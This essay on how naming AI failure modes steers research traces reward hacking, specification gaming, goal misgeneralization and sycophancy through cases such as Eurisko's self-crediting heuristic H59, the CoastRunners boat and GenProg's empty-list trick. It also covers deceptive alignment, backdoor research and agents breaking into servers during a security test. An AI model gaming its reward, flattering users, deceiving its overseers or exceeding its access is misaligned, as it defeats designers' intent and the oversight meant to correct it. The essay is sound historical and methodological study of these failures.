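# How giving a name to an AI failure mode steers later research

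## Four AI failures and what it means to name one

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system behaves badly. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have named many failure modes, and four of the best known are reward hacking, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and sycophancy. Systems behaved in most of these ways before researchers had settled on the names. Naming a problem may attract work that it would not otherwise get, but a name tends to appear alongside other things that attract work, so it is hard to establish whether the name had any effect by itself.

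### What the four names refer to

In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an agent, a program that takes actions, to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, here based on the game's score. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track,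 it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted, and the agent scored well while failing at the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term reward hacking for cases like this, in which the designer's written objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. The term has since taken on two senses. Here it has the plain one, which is scoring highly on a reward or test without doing what its designer wanted.

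Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell the boat story as an example of specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term also covers behaviour outside reinforcement learning, and even human behaviour, such as a student copying homework to get the right answers.

Goal misgeneralization is a different fault, though it can look similar on video. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training objective was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers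 put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. The objective rewarded only reaching the coin, but throughout training, running to the right had also led to it.

One quick way to tell the boat from the coin-runner is to compare their rewards. The boat's was very high while it misbehaved, and the coin-runner's was low. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two failures by whether the designer's specification is flawed, as in specification gaming, or sound, as in goal misgeneralization, where the system ends up with an unintended goal anyway. They also separate goal misgeneralization from ordinary breakdown. When they turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is a failure of skill, not evidence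 about its goals.

Sycophancy comes from a different way of producing the reward. No formula measures whether a chat assistant's answer is good, so developers commonly rely on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that this second model scores highly. Predicted approval is again a proxy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replies that this doesn't sound right and asks whether it is sure, the assistant apologises and changes its answer to India. The paper defines sycophancy as a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways, though other definitions exist.

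These categories overlap. Krakovna and colleagues' examples of specification gaming include a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. An assistant that wins approval by dropping a correct answer is doing something similar, and sycophancy could reasonably be classed as reward hacking in which the reward is a person's good opinion. The overlap matters later, because anyone who counts research on sycophancy, or dates its first appearance, has to decide whether to include the robot hand.

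### Occurrence, report, coinage and uptake

Each name for an AI failure involves four events that are easy to confuse. A behaviour occurs, someone reports it, someone coins a name for it, and other people adopt the name in papers, benchmarks or policies. In this report, "coinage" means the first documented use of the name that later became standard, and "uptake" means its use by people other than those who coined it.

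On 21 December 2016, Clark and Amodei reported that the boat had circled its lagoon. They wrote about faulty and misspecified reward functions but did not use the term reward hacking, although a paper with Amodei as first author had used it by June. Others later took up the example, not always under the same term. Krakovna and colleagues called the boat's behaviour specification gaming in 2020, and in 2022 *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opened with the boat as a familiar case of a proxy gone wrong.

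Occurrence is the hardest of the four events for historians to date. Amodei and colleagues note that reward problems in existing systems often go undetected inside a larger system, and an engineer who does notice one may patch it and tell nobody. Historians therefore have only the reports to work from.

Naming a failure adds to a report of it the claim that many cases are of the same kind. Amodei and colleagues defend this claim for reward hacking by arguing that its instances have general causes, for example that an agent can check its success only through imperfect perceptions. They were responding to the possible objection that the instances have little in common, that each reflects a lapse by an individual designer, and that there is nothing here for machine learning research to study. The claim that cases belong together can be right or wrong, and a name that grouped unrelated mistakes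 would be a bad one however widely it spread.

Several people may make the assertion at once in different words. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, uses "reward gaming". Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, complains mildly that these failures "go by a variety of names" and lists Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, faulty reward functions, strategic behaviour and reward hacking among them. The coinage can be identified only afterwards, because its definition refers to the name that caught on.

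### The naming gap

The naming gap is the time between the first documented report of a behaviour and the coining of its name, and it is negative if the name came first. If reward hacking was named in June 2016 (an uncertain date, since Manheim credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom) and the boat was the first report, the gap is minus six months. But there were earlier cases. Amodei and colleagues themselves mention a circuit, produced by a genetic algorithm, that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. Manheim's examples include a program that handled a sorting task by returning an empty list, for which he cites a 2013 source. Counting from that report, the gap is about three years. If human institutions count, the first report could be Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people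 use it as a target. Manheim cites a 1975 source for it, which makes the gap about forty-one years.

These figures are calculated correctly, but each depends on a decision about which earlier events count as *the same behaviour*, and people usually make that decision after they know the name. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming, partly by merging existing lists. Such searches turn up older and older cases, so a popular name tends to acquire a long naming gap because more people have looked for earlier examples.

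Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty in dating discoveries. In *Scientific Discovery*, Schindler defends Thomas Kuhn's view that a discovery requires both seeing that something exists and grasping what it is. Joseph Priestley isolated impure oxygen but took it for air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and Lavoisier's conception was also mistaken. Kuhn would say only that oxygen was discovered sometime between 1774 and 1777. Schindler adds a case from geology. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff detected a striped magnetic pattern on the Pacific sea floor in the 1950s, but they tried to explain only the positive stripes and ignored the negative ones. They reported the pattern, but in a sense only half of it, and a correct description came only in 1963. An early account of an AI system exploiting a bug may likewise be a faithful record of an odd event by someone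 who did not see what was general in it.

A discovery is easier to date when the concept comes before the observation. Schindler's example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in the 1960s and confirmed in 2012 and 2013 with little argument about what they had found. Sycophancy is arguably closer to this pattern, since Sharma and colleagues trace the hypothesis behind it to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra. The analogy is limited, though, because Kuhn and Schindler are concerned with natural kinds such as oxygen and electrons, whereas a failure mode is a failure only relative to what some designer wanted. There may be no hidden fact that would settle the borderline cases. Having a name for something is also different from having the right concept of it. Priestley called his gas "dephlogisticated air", a name that reflected his mistaken theory of what it was.

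### Two claims about names

The *causal claim* is that a name causes research that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The *neglect claim* is that failures without a name get less work than they deserve. People who hold one tend to hold both, but neither implies the other. Names might speed up research even if unnamed failures already get enough attention, because engineers fix them quietly or researchers study them under an older heading. Langosco and colleagues, for example, say that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, but they also note that it resembles a known problem in supervised learning, where models rely on unreliable features. Conversely, unnamed failures might be badly neglected for reasons that a name would not change, such as being hard to provoke in a laboratory.

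A count of papers that contain the name is nearly worthless as evidence for the causal claim. The count is zero before the name is coined, so it rises if anyone uses the name at all. For the claim to hold, work on the behaviour, under any description, has to grow more than it would have without the name. At least five confounders, other things that could explain the growth, make this hard to show.

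The most serious rival explanation is that the models improved. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this may be why such problems had received so little study. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong specification that a poorer one would miss. On this account, better systems produced more failures, the failures led to the papers, and the name had no effect. Comparing a named failure with an unnamed one that is about equally common and equally harmful in the same generation of models would help test this. If capability is the whole explanation, work on both should grow together. A name coined years before capable models is also informative, because if research stayed flat in the interval, the name was not sufficient to increase it.

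Public incidents have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Any later research on systems that subvert their own tests will partly be a response to that event, whatever term it uses. The order of dates can help separate the effect of an incident from the effect of a name. If growth in research begins at the incident, long after the name was coined, that is evidence against the name as the cause, and so is growth after an incident that nobody had a word for.

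A well-placed author could also make a phrase catch on and, separately, draw people to the topic. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, followed nearly 60,000 new scientific ideas, identified by their terms, through 38 million publications. They argue that the prominence of the authors who adopt a term matters only in combination with consistent usage, links to other prominent ideas and a fit with existing research. The journalist Melchor, in *Biomedical Innovations from Women Less Likely to Be Adopted*, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study, not yet peer-reviewed when she wrote, that tracked new phrases in biomedical papers from 1980 to 2008. It found that ideas originating with women and minorities were less likely to spread.

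*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems at once: reward hacking, negative side effects, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. Because all five appeared in the same paper, its authors' reputations cannot explain why one did better afterwards than another. The comparison is still imperfect, since by the paper's own account safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature and reward hacking had much less.

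The effect of easy measurement is harder to separate from the effect of the name, since the same paper often introduces both a name and a test. Sharma and colleagues released their code and data, and one of their main tests is to ask a question, object to the answer, and ask again. Almost any group with access to a chatbot can repeat that. To show goal misgeneralization, a group has to train a system in one setting, test it in another, and then argue that its behaviour pursues a particular wrong goal. If sycophancy has attracted more papers, the ease of running experiments could explain much of the difference. When the name and the test appeared at different times, one can check which of them the growth in papers followed. Otherwise, the useful cases are failures that have a name but no convenient test, or a convenient test but no name.

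The last confounder is that naming may result from interest that already existed. Researchers coin terms for things they are about to work on, and some of the papers published after a term is coined were already under way. An experiment can remove all five confounders by giving people the same description of a failure with or without a label, assigned at random. But such an experiment measures individuals' judgements over a few minutes, and the causal claim is about what a field does over years.

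The claim that unnamed failures get less attention than they deserve needs different evidence. It requires a standard for how much attention a failure deserves, presumably based on how often it happens and how much harm it does, and nobody has good figures on either for most failure modes. It also requires a sample of unnamed failures, which are hard to collect because people search the literature by words. Anyone who finds one has to describe it to list it, and a description that others can recognise and repeat is already close to being a name.

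## Theories of how a name could direct research

A name might direct research in five ways. It might help researchers find older reports, give newcomers something definite to work on, bring credit to the person who coined it, carry assumptions into the work, or draw attention away from whatever it does not cover. Sociologists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have described versions of all five mechanisms, mostly without AI failures in mind, and each mechanism leads to testable predictions. A simpler explanation for the research that follows a name is that researchers coin names for problems that are already becoming important.

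### Finding scattered reports

Suppose ten engineers each report that a system cheated on its test. If they all use the same name for the behavior, anyone who finds one report can search for that name and find the other nine, so the reports form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 linked pairs. If they use five different descriptions, with two engineers using each, a search from any report finds only one other, and there are 5 linked pairs. The systems behaved identically in both cases, but a reader can see that the problem recurs when the reports share a name, while five descriptions make it look like a handful of oddities. An eleventh engineer would add ten pairs by using the common name, but only two by using one of the five descriptions.

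The sum holds only if all ten reports describe the same failure. Suppose that six describe systems exploiting a flaw in the test and four describe systems pursuing a wrong goal. Putting all ten under one name still links 45 pairs of reports, but only 15 + 6 = 21 of those pairs describe the same failure. The other 24 mislead anyone who follows them.

The Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley made scattered finds useful by pooling them. Star and Griesemer (1989) studied its early decades in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know which features of the environment limit where a species lives. A single specimen couldn't answer that, so he needed lists of the species present at each place, which he could lay over maps of factors such as temperature and rainfall. He depended on amateur collectors for many of the specimens,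 so he had them record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. This let him combine finds from people who knew little or no evolutionary theory.

Grinnell's system also depended on collectors recording where they caught each specimen. Records that agreed on the species name but left out the location would have been no use to him. Similarly, an AI report that mentions reward hacking without describing the task, the reward and what the system did will turn up in a search, but researchers can't combine it with other reports.

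A shared term can also lead readers to papers that use it to mean something else. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of "covariate shift", a technical term for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs that leaves the correct label for any given input the same. An influential paper on batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, used the term for any change in the distribution of inputs. When Lipton and Steinhardt wrote, that paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term.

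Readers can sometimes find related work without a common word, by following citations. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls reading a 1961 article by the sociologist Robert Merton about "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. The article supported Garfield's interest in using the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, to demonstrate replications whose authors did not know they were repeating earlier work. If people who described an AI failure in different words were already citing one another before they settled on a term, the term can have done little to help them find each other's work. The idea that a name helps researchers find earlier reports would also be weakened if authors overlooked those reports as often after the name was coined as before.

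### A task for newcomers

A graduate student who has found earlier reports of a problem still needs to know what to do next. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), used interviews and laboratory observation to study why so many American cancer researchers moved to one approach within a few years. She argues that its promoters offered a standardized package, meaning a theory together with a routine method for testing it. The theory was that normal genes in the cell can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The method was recombinant DNA technology, which lets biologists cut, copy and move pieces of DNA.

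The routine part mattered a great deal. Separating lengths of DNA in a centrifuge had taken "golden hands", and few laboratories separated DNA until standard procedures and equipment for electrophoresis, an easier technique, came on the market. By 1982 a leading laboratory had published a manual of recipes. The biologist Walter Gilbert described a student with no sequencing experience who worked out about 1,000 bases of a small ring of bacterial DNA in seven months and the rest in another six. Oncogene researchers also sent out so many probes, ready-made pieces of DNA for locating particular genes, that one laboratory had a technician doing nothing else. With these resources, a laboratory could turn "cancer" into what Fujimura calls a doable problem, one that it can investigate with the staff and equipment it has or can get cheaply, and whose results will satisfy an audience.

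An AI counterpart is the research programme on model organisms of misalignment. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger discusses work at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers deliberately create models that misbehave in a particular way, study how the misbehaviour arises, and try to remove it. The title of one of the papers, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", names a failure that others had already made familiar. The method is general enough that a newcomer can pick a named failure, build a model that has it and test a remedy. A failure created this way may not be representative of the one researchers fear, and the interview discusses this question for another of the papers, "Sleeper Agents".

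The name's contribution to such a package is less clear. Star and Griesemer give some reason to think that the method could work without one. Grinnell instructed collectors how to preserve an animal but not why, which allowed people with different beliefs about evolution, or none, to contribute. But Fujimura says that the technology was not solely responsible for the bandwagon. The oncogene theory gave researchers a way to explain what their results were about, and its proponents claimed that it connected research on tumour viruses with research on human tumours without a viral cause. A name for a failure mode is hardly a theory, but a good one might help a little in the same way. A student who has made a model change its answers under pressure can at least use it to tell a supervisor what the experiment is about.

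Names may also help people with different aims work together. Star and Griesemer call something that does this a *boundary object*. Several groups share it, and it is flexible enough to suit each group's needs but robust enough that all of them recognise it. At the museum they studied, one boundary object was the state of California. Amateurs and conservationists drew maps of it that showed campsites and trails, while biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones. Similarly, an engineer might use "reward hacking" to label a bug, a theorist to describe an instance of a general problem, and a regulator to list a risk. If Star and Griesemer are right that people can cooperate without consensus, some vagueness in the name helps here, although it hinders retrieval.

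One way to test this mechanism is to look at who writes the new papers. If a name and method together give newcomers a task, much of the growth should come after the method is available, from people who had not worked on the behaviour before. If most of the papers come from groups that already studied the behaviour and have only started using the name in their titles, the name and method recruited few newcomers. If a method spread just as fast for a behaviour without a settled name, that would show that the name was unnecessary.

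### Credit

Scientists also choose work that will be recognised as theirs. Fujimura describes researchers who build careers on publications and need results within a few years. A tumour virologist told her that funding agencies would not support them otherwise. When someone names an odd behaviour, later authors can refer to it with a phrase instead of summarising a paragraph of description, and they are expected to cite the source of the phrase. A name thus makes an observation count as a contribution, and the prospect of credit could persuade people to do work they would otherwise leave undone.

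A name can also draw attention to a whole research programme. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract notice and money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth. The label also set his approach apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's programme for studying feedback and control. On this account, it did not describe a new discovery, because researchers already had both logic-based and neural approaches to computation.

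If credit goes to whoever coins the term, each group has a reason to coin its own, and reports of the same failure end up under different names. That may be part of why reward hacking, reward gaming and specification gaming all came into use within a few years of each other, although the terms also differ somewhat in scope. Until one term becomes standard, related reports are harder to find.

To test whether the prospect of credit for coining a name leads to new research, one could compare how often later papers cite the first report of a behaviour with how often they cite the paper that named it. Equal numbers would mean that the coiner gained no extra citations from the name. A large advantage for the coiner would be only weak support, because it would show that names redistribute credit among people who have already done the work, but not that the prospect of credit led to work that nobody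 would otherwise have done.

### Assumptions inside a word

Lipton and Steinhardt's main complaint about terminology is that a technical term with a suggestive everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques and "reading comprehension" as the name of a task. Elsewhere they cite a study of one such task, built from news passages, in which 73 percent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2 percent required several, so a system could do well on it without comprehending much. Once a field has given a suggestive word a technical meaning, they argue, later authors confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it. The worry is an old one in AI, and they recall that Drew McDermott chastised the field for its lack of self-discipline in 1976.

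LaCroix and colleagues offer an explanation of why such words persist. They use the term *strategic polysemy* for cases where people benefit from using a word in a narrow technical sense and a richer everyday sense at the same time. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in practice it often means training on a proxy such as a reward model. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that misperceives, though a language model that invents a citation has no perceptions to get wrong. A speaker can benefit from the richer sense and retreat to the narrow one when challenged, which the paper calls "glosslighting". LaCroix and colleagues define "strategic" by foreseeable effects and by the incentives that reward ambiguity, so the term does not imply a plan to deceive.

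Names for failures carry connotations. OpenAI's account of the boat that circled its lagoon attributed the failure to faulty reward functions, which places the fault in something a designer wrote. "Reward hacking" places it in the agent and makes the agent sound cunning. A researcher who starts from "faulty reward functions" may try to write a better reward, while one who starts from "reward hacking" may try to detect the agent's misbehavior. "Goal misgeneralization" implies that the system has a goal. "Sycophancy" is a human vice and implies a motive, but an experimenter records only that an answer changed after the user objected.

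A name's connotations can also be useful. Lipton and Steinhardt allow that, with proper qualification, a suggestive term can be a source of inspiration. A researcher who thinks of a model that abandons correct answers as a flatterer may well check whether it also overpraises its users' writing. That is a sensible experiment, and the phrase "answer instability" would probably not have prompted it.

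There is little evidence for the key step in this mechanism, that a term's connotations change what researchers choose to study. Lipton and Steinhardt selected their examples and say they do not offer a balanced survey. LaCroix and colleagues give a philosophical analysis of words in use. Both show that terms have misleading senses, but neither measures whether a researcher who reads a loaded term chooses a different project from one who reads a neutral term. If people given the same description under different labels drew the same conclusions and proposed the same remedies, the connotations would be harmless.

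### What the category leaves out

A category records some features of a case and discards others. Star and Griesemer class the species as an *ideal type*, a description that fits no specimen exactly and is useful to many people because it omits local detail. The physical collection had gaps too. Whether a museum kept an animal's soft parts depended on the available techniques, the conventions for preserving the outside and which parts people commonly studied, so a later researcher interested in livers might have found none. In the same way, if engineers file AI incidents under existing headings, they may put incidents that fit none of them under "other" or not file them at all.

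The term "boundary object" spread widely, but much of the original idea was left behind. Star, who co-invented the term, describes this in *This is Not a Boundary Object*. The 1989 article gave boundary objects three components, but later users concentrated on one of them, the freedom of different groups to interpret the same object differently.

AI safety researchers argued over this problem in September 2022, in the comments on an online post now called *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability). Deceptive alignment is a hypothesised failure in which an AI system appears to have the goals its developers want and passes their checks while aiming at something else. The post's author urged researchers to prioritise it and resolved to ask, before starting any new project, how it would help with deceptive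 alignment. This is one person's stated intention, but it is a direct example of someone using a named failure to choose research.

A commenter posting as johnswentworth called the advice actively harmful. He objected that the post began with any system that looks aligned but is not, then shifted to the much narrower case of a system that is "actively adversarial but pretends not to be". Most of the failures that worried him fitted the first description, and none of them had to fit the second. He thought that people who concentrate on one failure mode typically make this mistake and consider fewer possibilities than their own argument covers. Since powerful AI will certainly bring surprises, he argued, a solution designed for one imagined scenario is likely to fail in others.

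Another commenter defended the focus, arguing that it is extremely hard to do good work directly on unknown problems and that research goes better with as concrete a failure as possible to work on, starting with the most worrying. This commenter defined the failure as a model looking aligned because it is gaming its training for some ulterior goal, and estimated a chance of about 60 percent that, if things went badly, people looking back would judge such deception to have been part of the problem.

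The critic accepted that research needs concrete failures, but he thought the definition was still far too narrow. He drew a rule from his time as a software engineer. Anyone building a code library should have at least three uses in mind, as different from one another as possible, because the library will work badly for any use that is far from all three. He wanted the same for research. The two agreed that a definite target helps, but disagreed about how many targets a field needs before its solutions can be trusted on problems that nobody has described.

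A third commenter proposed that researchers hold back some scenarios while they devise a solution, then check whether it works on those too. Failures outside the category would thus test the work done inside it. Another participant complained that the post's definition was so broad that it lumped together distinct kinds of research, yet still left out containment, governance and forecasting. The author accepted much of the criticism, softened the title, and admitted that the definition had shifted between failing to understand a model and a model hiding something.

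Nobody in the thread showed that a narrow definition had caused any neglected problem to lose researchers, though the mechanism predicts such losses. The mechanism would look weak if failures outside the popular categories got as much work as they deserve, or if researchers regularly widened a category to fit awkward cases.

### Whether names only mark growth

Fujimura's funding figures for oncogene research could easily lead a reader to credit a name with too much. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had no category for oncogenes in its database of funded projects before 1983. That year it listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million, and by 1987 the number had risen twelvefold to 648, worth $103.2 million. But the National Cancer Institute had been moving its basic research money towards molecular biology since 1978, and NIH support for work on genetic manipulation in cancer rose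 from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Administrators presumably added the category because there were by then enough projects to need one. Fujimura's totals come from keywords in that database, so the count of oncogene projects could hardly have started any earlier.

The rival account generalises from cases like this. People start working on a problem for whatever reason, find they need a word for it, and choose one. Later papers use the word but would have been written even without it.

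The account gets further support from a principle that Merton (1987), in *Three Fragments From a Sociologist's Notebooks*, calls "establishing the phenomenon". Scientists should show that something exists before they explain why it exists. Researchers who follow this rule will not normally settle on a name until they have evidence that a behaviour recurs, and that evidence is itself a good reason for others to study it. The evidence would then be a common cause of the name and the growth in research. Merton adds that scientists universally accept the rule in the abstract but depart from it in practice, so they may sometimes name a behaviour before they have the evidence.

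Multiple discoveries support the same conclusion. Merton (1963) emphasises that the same facts are repeatedly rediscovered. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog's summary of his earlier article, concludes that if several scientists make a discovery without access to one another's work, no individual mind can explain it. Something similar seems to apply to names. When several groups name the same failure at about the same time, the problem was probably ready to be noticed, and the others would have drawn attention to it even if one group had kept quiet.

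This is a strong argument against treating any particular name as indispensable, but it does not show that names are useless. One of the blog's examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were unknown after his death, so other scientists had to make them again. Under the retrieval mechanism, a shared word helps prevent this kind of wasted effort. Multiples show that a discovery would have come eventually, but not that it would have come as soon, or that the people who made it could have built on each other's results.

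Fujimura's explanation of the later growth also complicates the rival account. By 1984, she says, the bandwagon was sustained by its own momentum, and researchers joined primarily because it was a bandwagon. When growth attracts more growth in this way, a small early advantage can have large effects later. A convenient name might provide that advantage even if it could not start a field, but counts of papers are especially bad at detecting advantages that small.

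The view that names merely follow growth in research would be hard to defend if research grew soon after somebody named a failure that nobody had yet observed, while models and tools stayed much the same. Even if names don't affect how much research is done, they could affect what it is about. For example, the number of papers on systems that cheat their tests might have risen by the same amount under any name, but the choice between "faulty reward functions" and "reward hacking" could still affect how many of those papers try to repair the test and how many try to catch the system cheating.

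## Reward hacking and specification gaming: decades of reports before a name

Reward hacking is a good first test of these theories because the behaviour is much older than the name. An early case comes from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb. As Lenat explained in a 1983 article, Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so they could examine and change one another. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, and when several applied to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest worth, other things being equal. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, worth could rise to a maximum of 1,000, and a separate entry recorded who had created each concept. At first these entries always named Lenat, but as Eurisko ran, more and more of them named a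 heuristic.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not at first see why it was so good. When they watched it run, they found that whenever Eurisko produced a valuable new conjecture, H59 recorded itself as one of the discoverers. They stopped this by moving part of the code into a section that heuristics could not modify.

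### Reports from 1983 to 2013

Many early cases come from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions, varies them at random and keeps those that score best on a fitness function, a measure the researcher writes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from the people who saw them. In the best known, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. He selected them for average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. Sims then let each creature settle before he started timing it. In simulated water, other creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the physics calculation pushed them along at unrealistic speeds.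 Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy. On his web page for the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt was trying to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Solutions scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and he grew suspicious. The programs were applying a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress.

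A year later the same kind of problem appeared in reinforcement learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Suppose the reward is one point for each metre gained and the goal is far away. A lap with a radius of 20 metres would bring the bicycle 40 metres closer and then take it 40 metres back, so the agent would get 40 points per lap. With a matching penalty for riding away, it would get none.

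| Date | System | Measure | What earned the high score | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1983 | Eurisko | Worth of each heuristic | H59 claimed a share in other discoveries | Put part of the code out of the heuristics' reach |
| 1994 | Sims's creatures | Average ground speed | Growing tall and falling over | Let creatures settle before timing them |
| 1997 | Tic-tac-toe player in a university class | Games won | Choosing a square so distant that opponents' programs ran out of memory | Not known |
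| 1997 | Feldt's aircraft brake | Low mechanical stress | Overflowing the force calculation | Developed ideas about using evolution to test software |
| 1998 | Bicycle agent | Riding towards the goal | Riding in circles | Warned that reward functions need great care |
| 2004 | Lego robot on a marked path | Staying on the path | Zigzagging backwards to repeat the first straight stretch | Added a reward for moving forward |
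| 2013 | GenProg, a program that repairs other programs | Tests passed | Returning an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted | Changed the tests or banned the behaviour |

Some of these dates are uncertain. For the tic-tac-toe player, 1997 is the year of the class, but the first published report may be much later, since most such stories circulated only by word of mouth. For GenProg, 2013 is the date of the source Manheim cites.

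Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups. Sims's falling creatures and GenProg's empty list went under "misspecified fitness functions", where the researcher had asked for the wrong thing. Feldt's overflow and Sims's twitching swimmers went under "unintended debugging", which is useful because the search exposes faults that might otherwise remain in the simulator. The other two groups were solutions better than the researchers had expected and solutions that resembled those found in nature. People who knew these cases firsthand thus had a category close to reward hacking, but it covered a different set of cases.

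### June 2016 and the rival names

Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with whatever computes its reward. Theorists had already studied wireheading, and H59 comes close to it because it altered the records that determined its own worth. The new term covers six causes, one of which is tampering. Another is Goodhart's law. If a cleaning robot usually does better when it uses more bleach, and the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. A third is feedback, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. The term brought H59 and the bicycle under one heading, although H59 interfered with its own scoring and the bicycle agent only did what its reward function rewarded.

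Manheim credits Nick Bostrom with the term, but this is weak evidence for an earlier coinage, because he dates the Bostrom work he cites to 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2017 work may reprint an older text, but unless someone finds the phrase in one, June 2016 is the best date for the coinage.

Manheim's list of rival names also includes "proxyeconomics" and "distributional shift", but distributional shift does not mean the same thing as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues list it as a separate problem, in which the objective is correct but the system meets inputs unlike those it trained on, so a search for all of Manheim's terms would turn up some reports of that problem too. They also treat Goodhart's law as one cause of reward hacking, while Manheim treats it as another name for a similar failure.

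The naming gap for reward hacking is 33 years, counting from Eurisko in 1983. If the word "reward" limits the term to reinforcement learning, the count could start with the bicycle in 1998 instead, for a gap of 18 years. The longer figure fits Amodei and colleagues' usage better, because their examples include genetic algorithms, a form of digital evolution. Victoria Krakovna used "specification gaming" as the heading for a list of examples in April 2018, so the gaps for that term are 35 and 20 years from the same starting points.

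Reports did lead to research during the gap, but under other headings. Lehman and colleagues say that insights from Feldt's experiment led to theories about using evolution to find software bugs, and that others later recognised this as important early work for search-based software engineering. The bicycle paper belongs to research on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Nobody seems to have built a general account in those years of why systems exploit their measures. One reason may be that each case was easy to fix. Amodei and colleagues concede that these problems may not occur in relatively simple systems, or that developers can correct them along the way without much harm.

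### Krakovna's list

Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, started her list with 30 examples. She merged existing lists, including those of Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, and Lehman and colleagues, put the entries into a common format, and let anyone submit more through a form. By the time she looked back on the project, contributors had added 20 examples, and she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it. She called specification gaming a somewhat vague category, meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution, and she left out submissions that were merely surprising.

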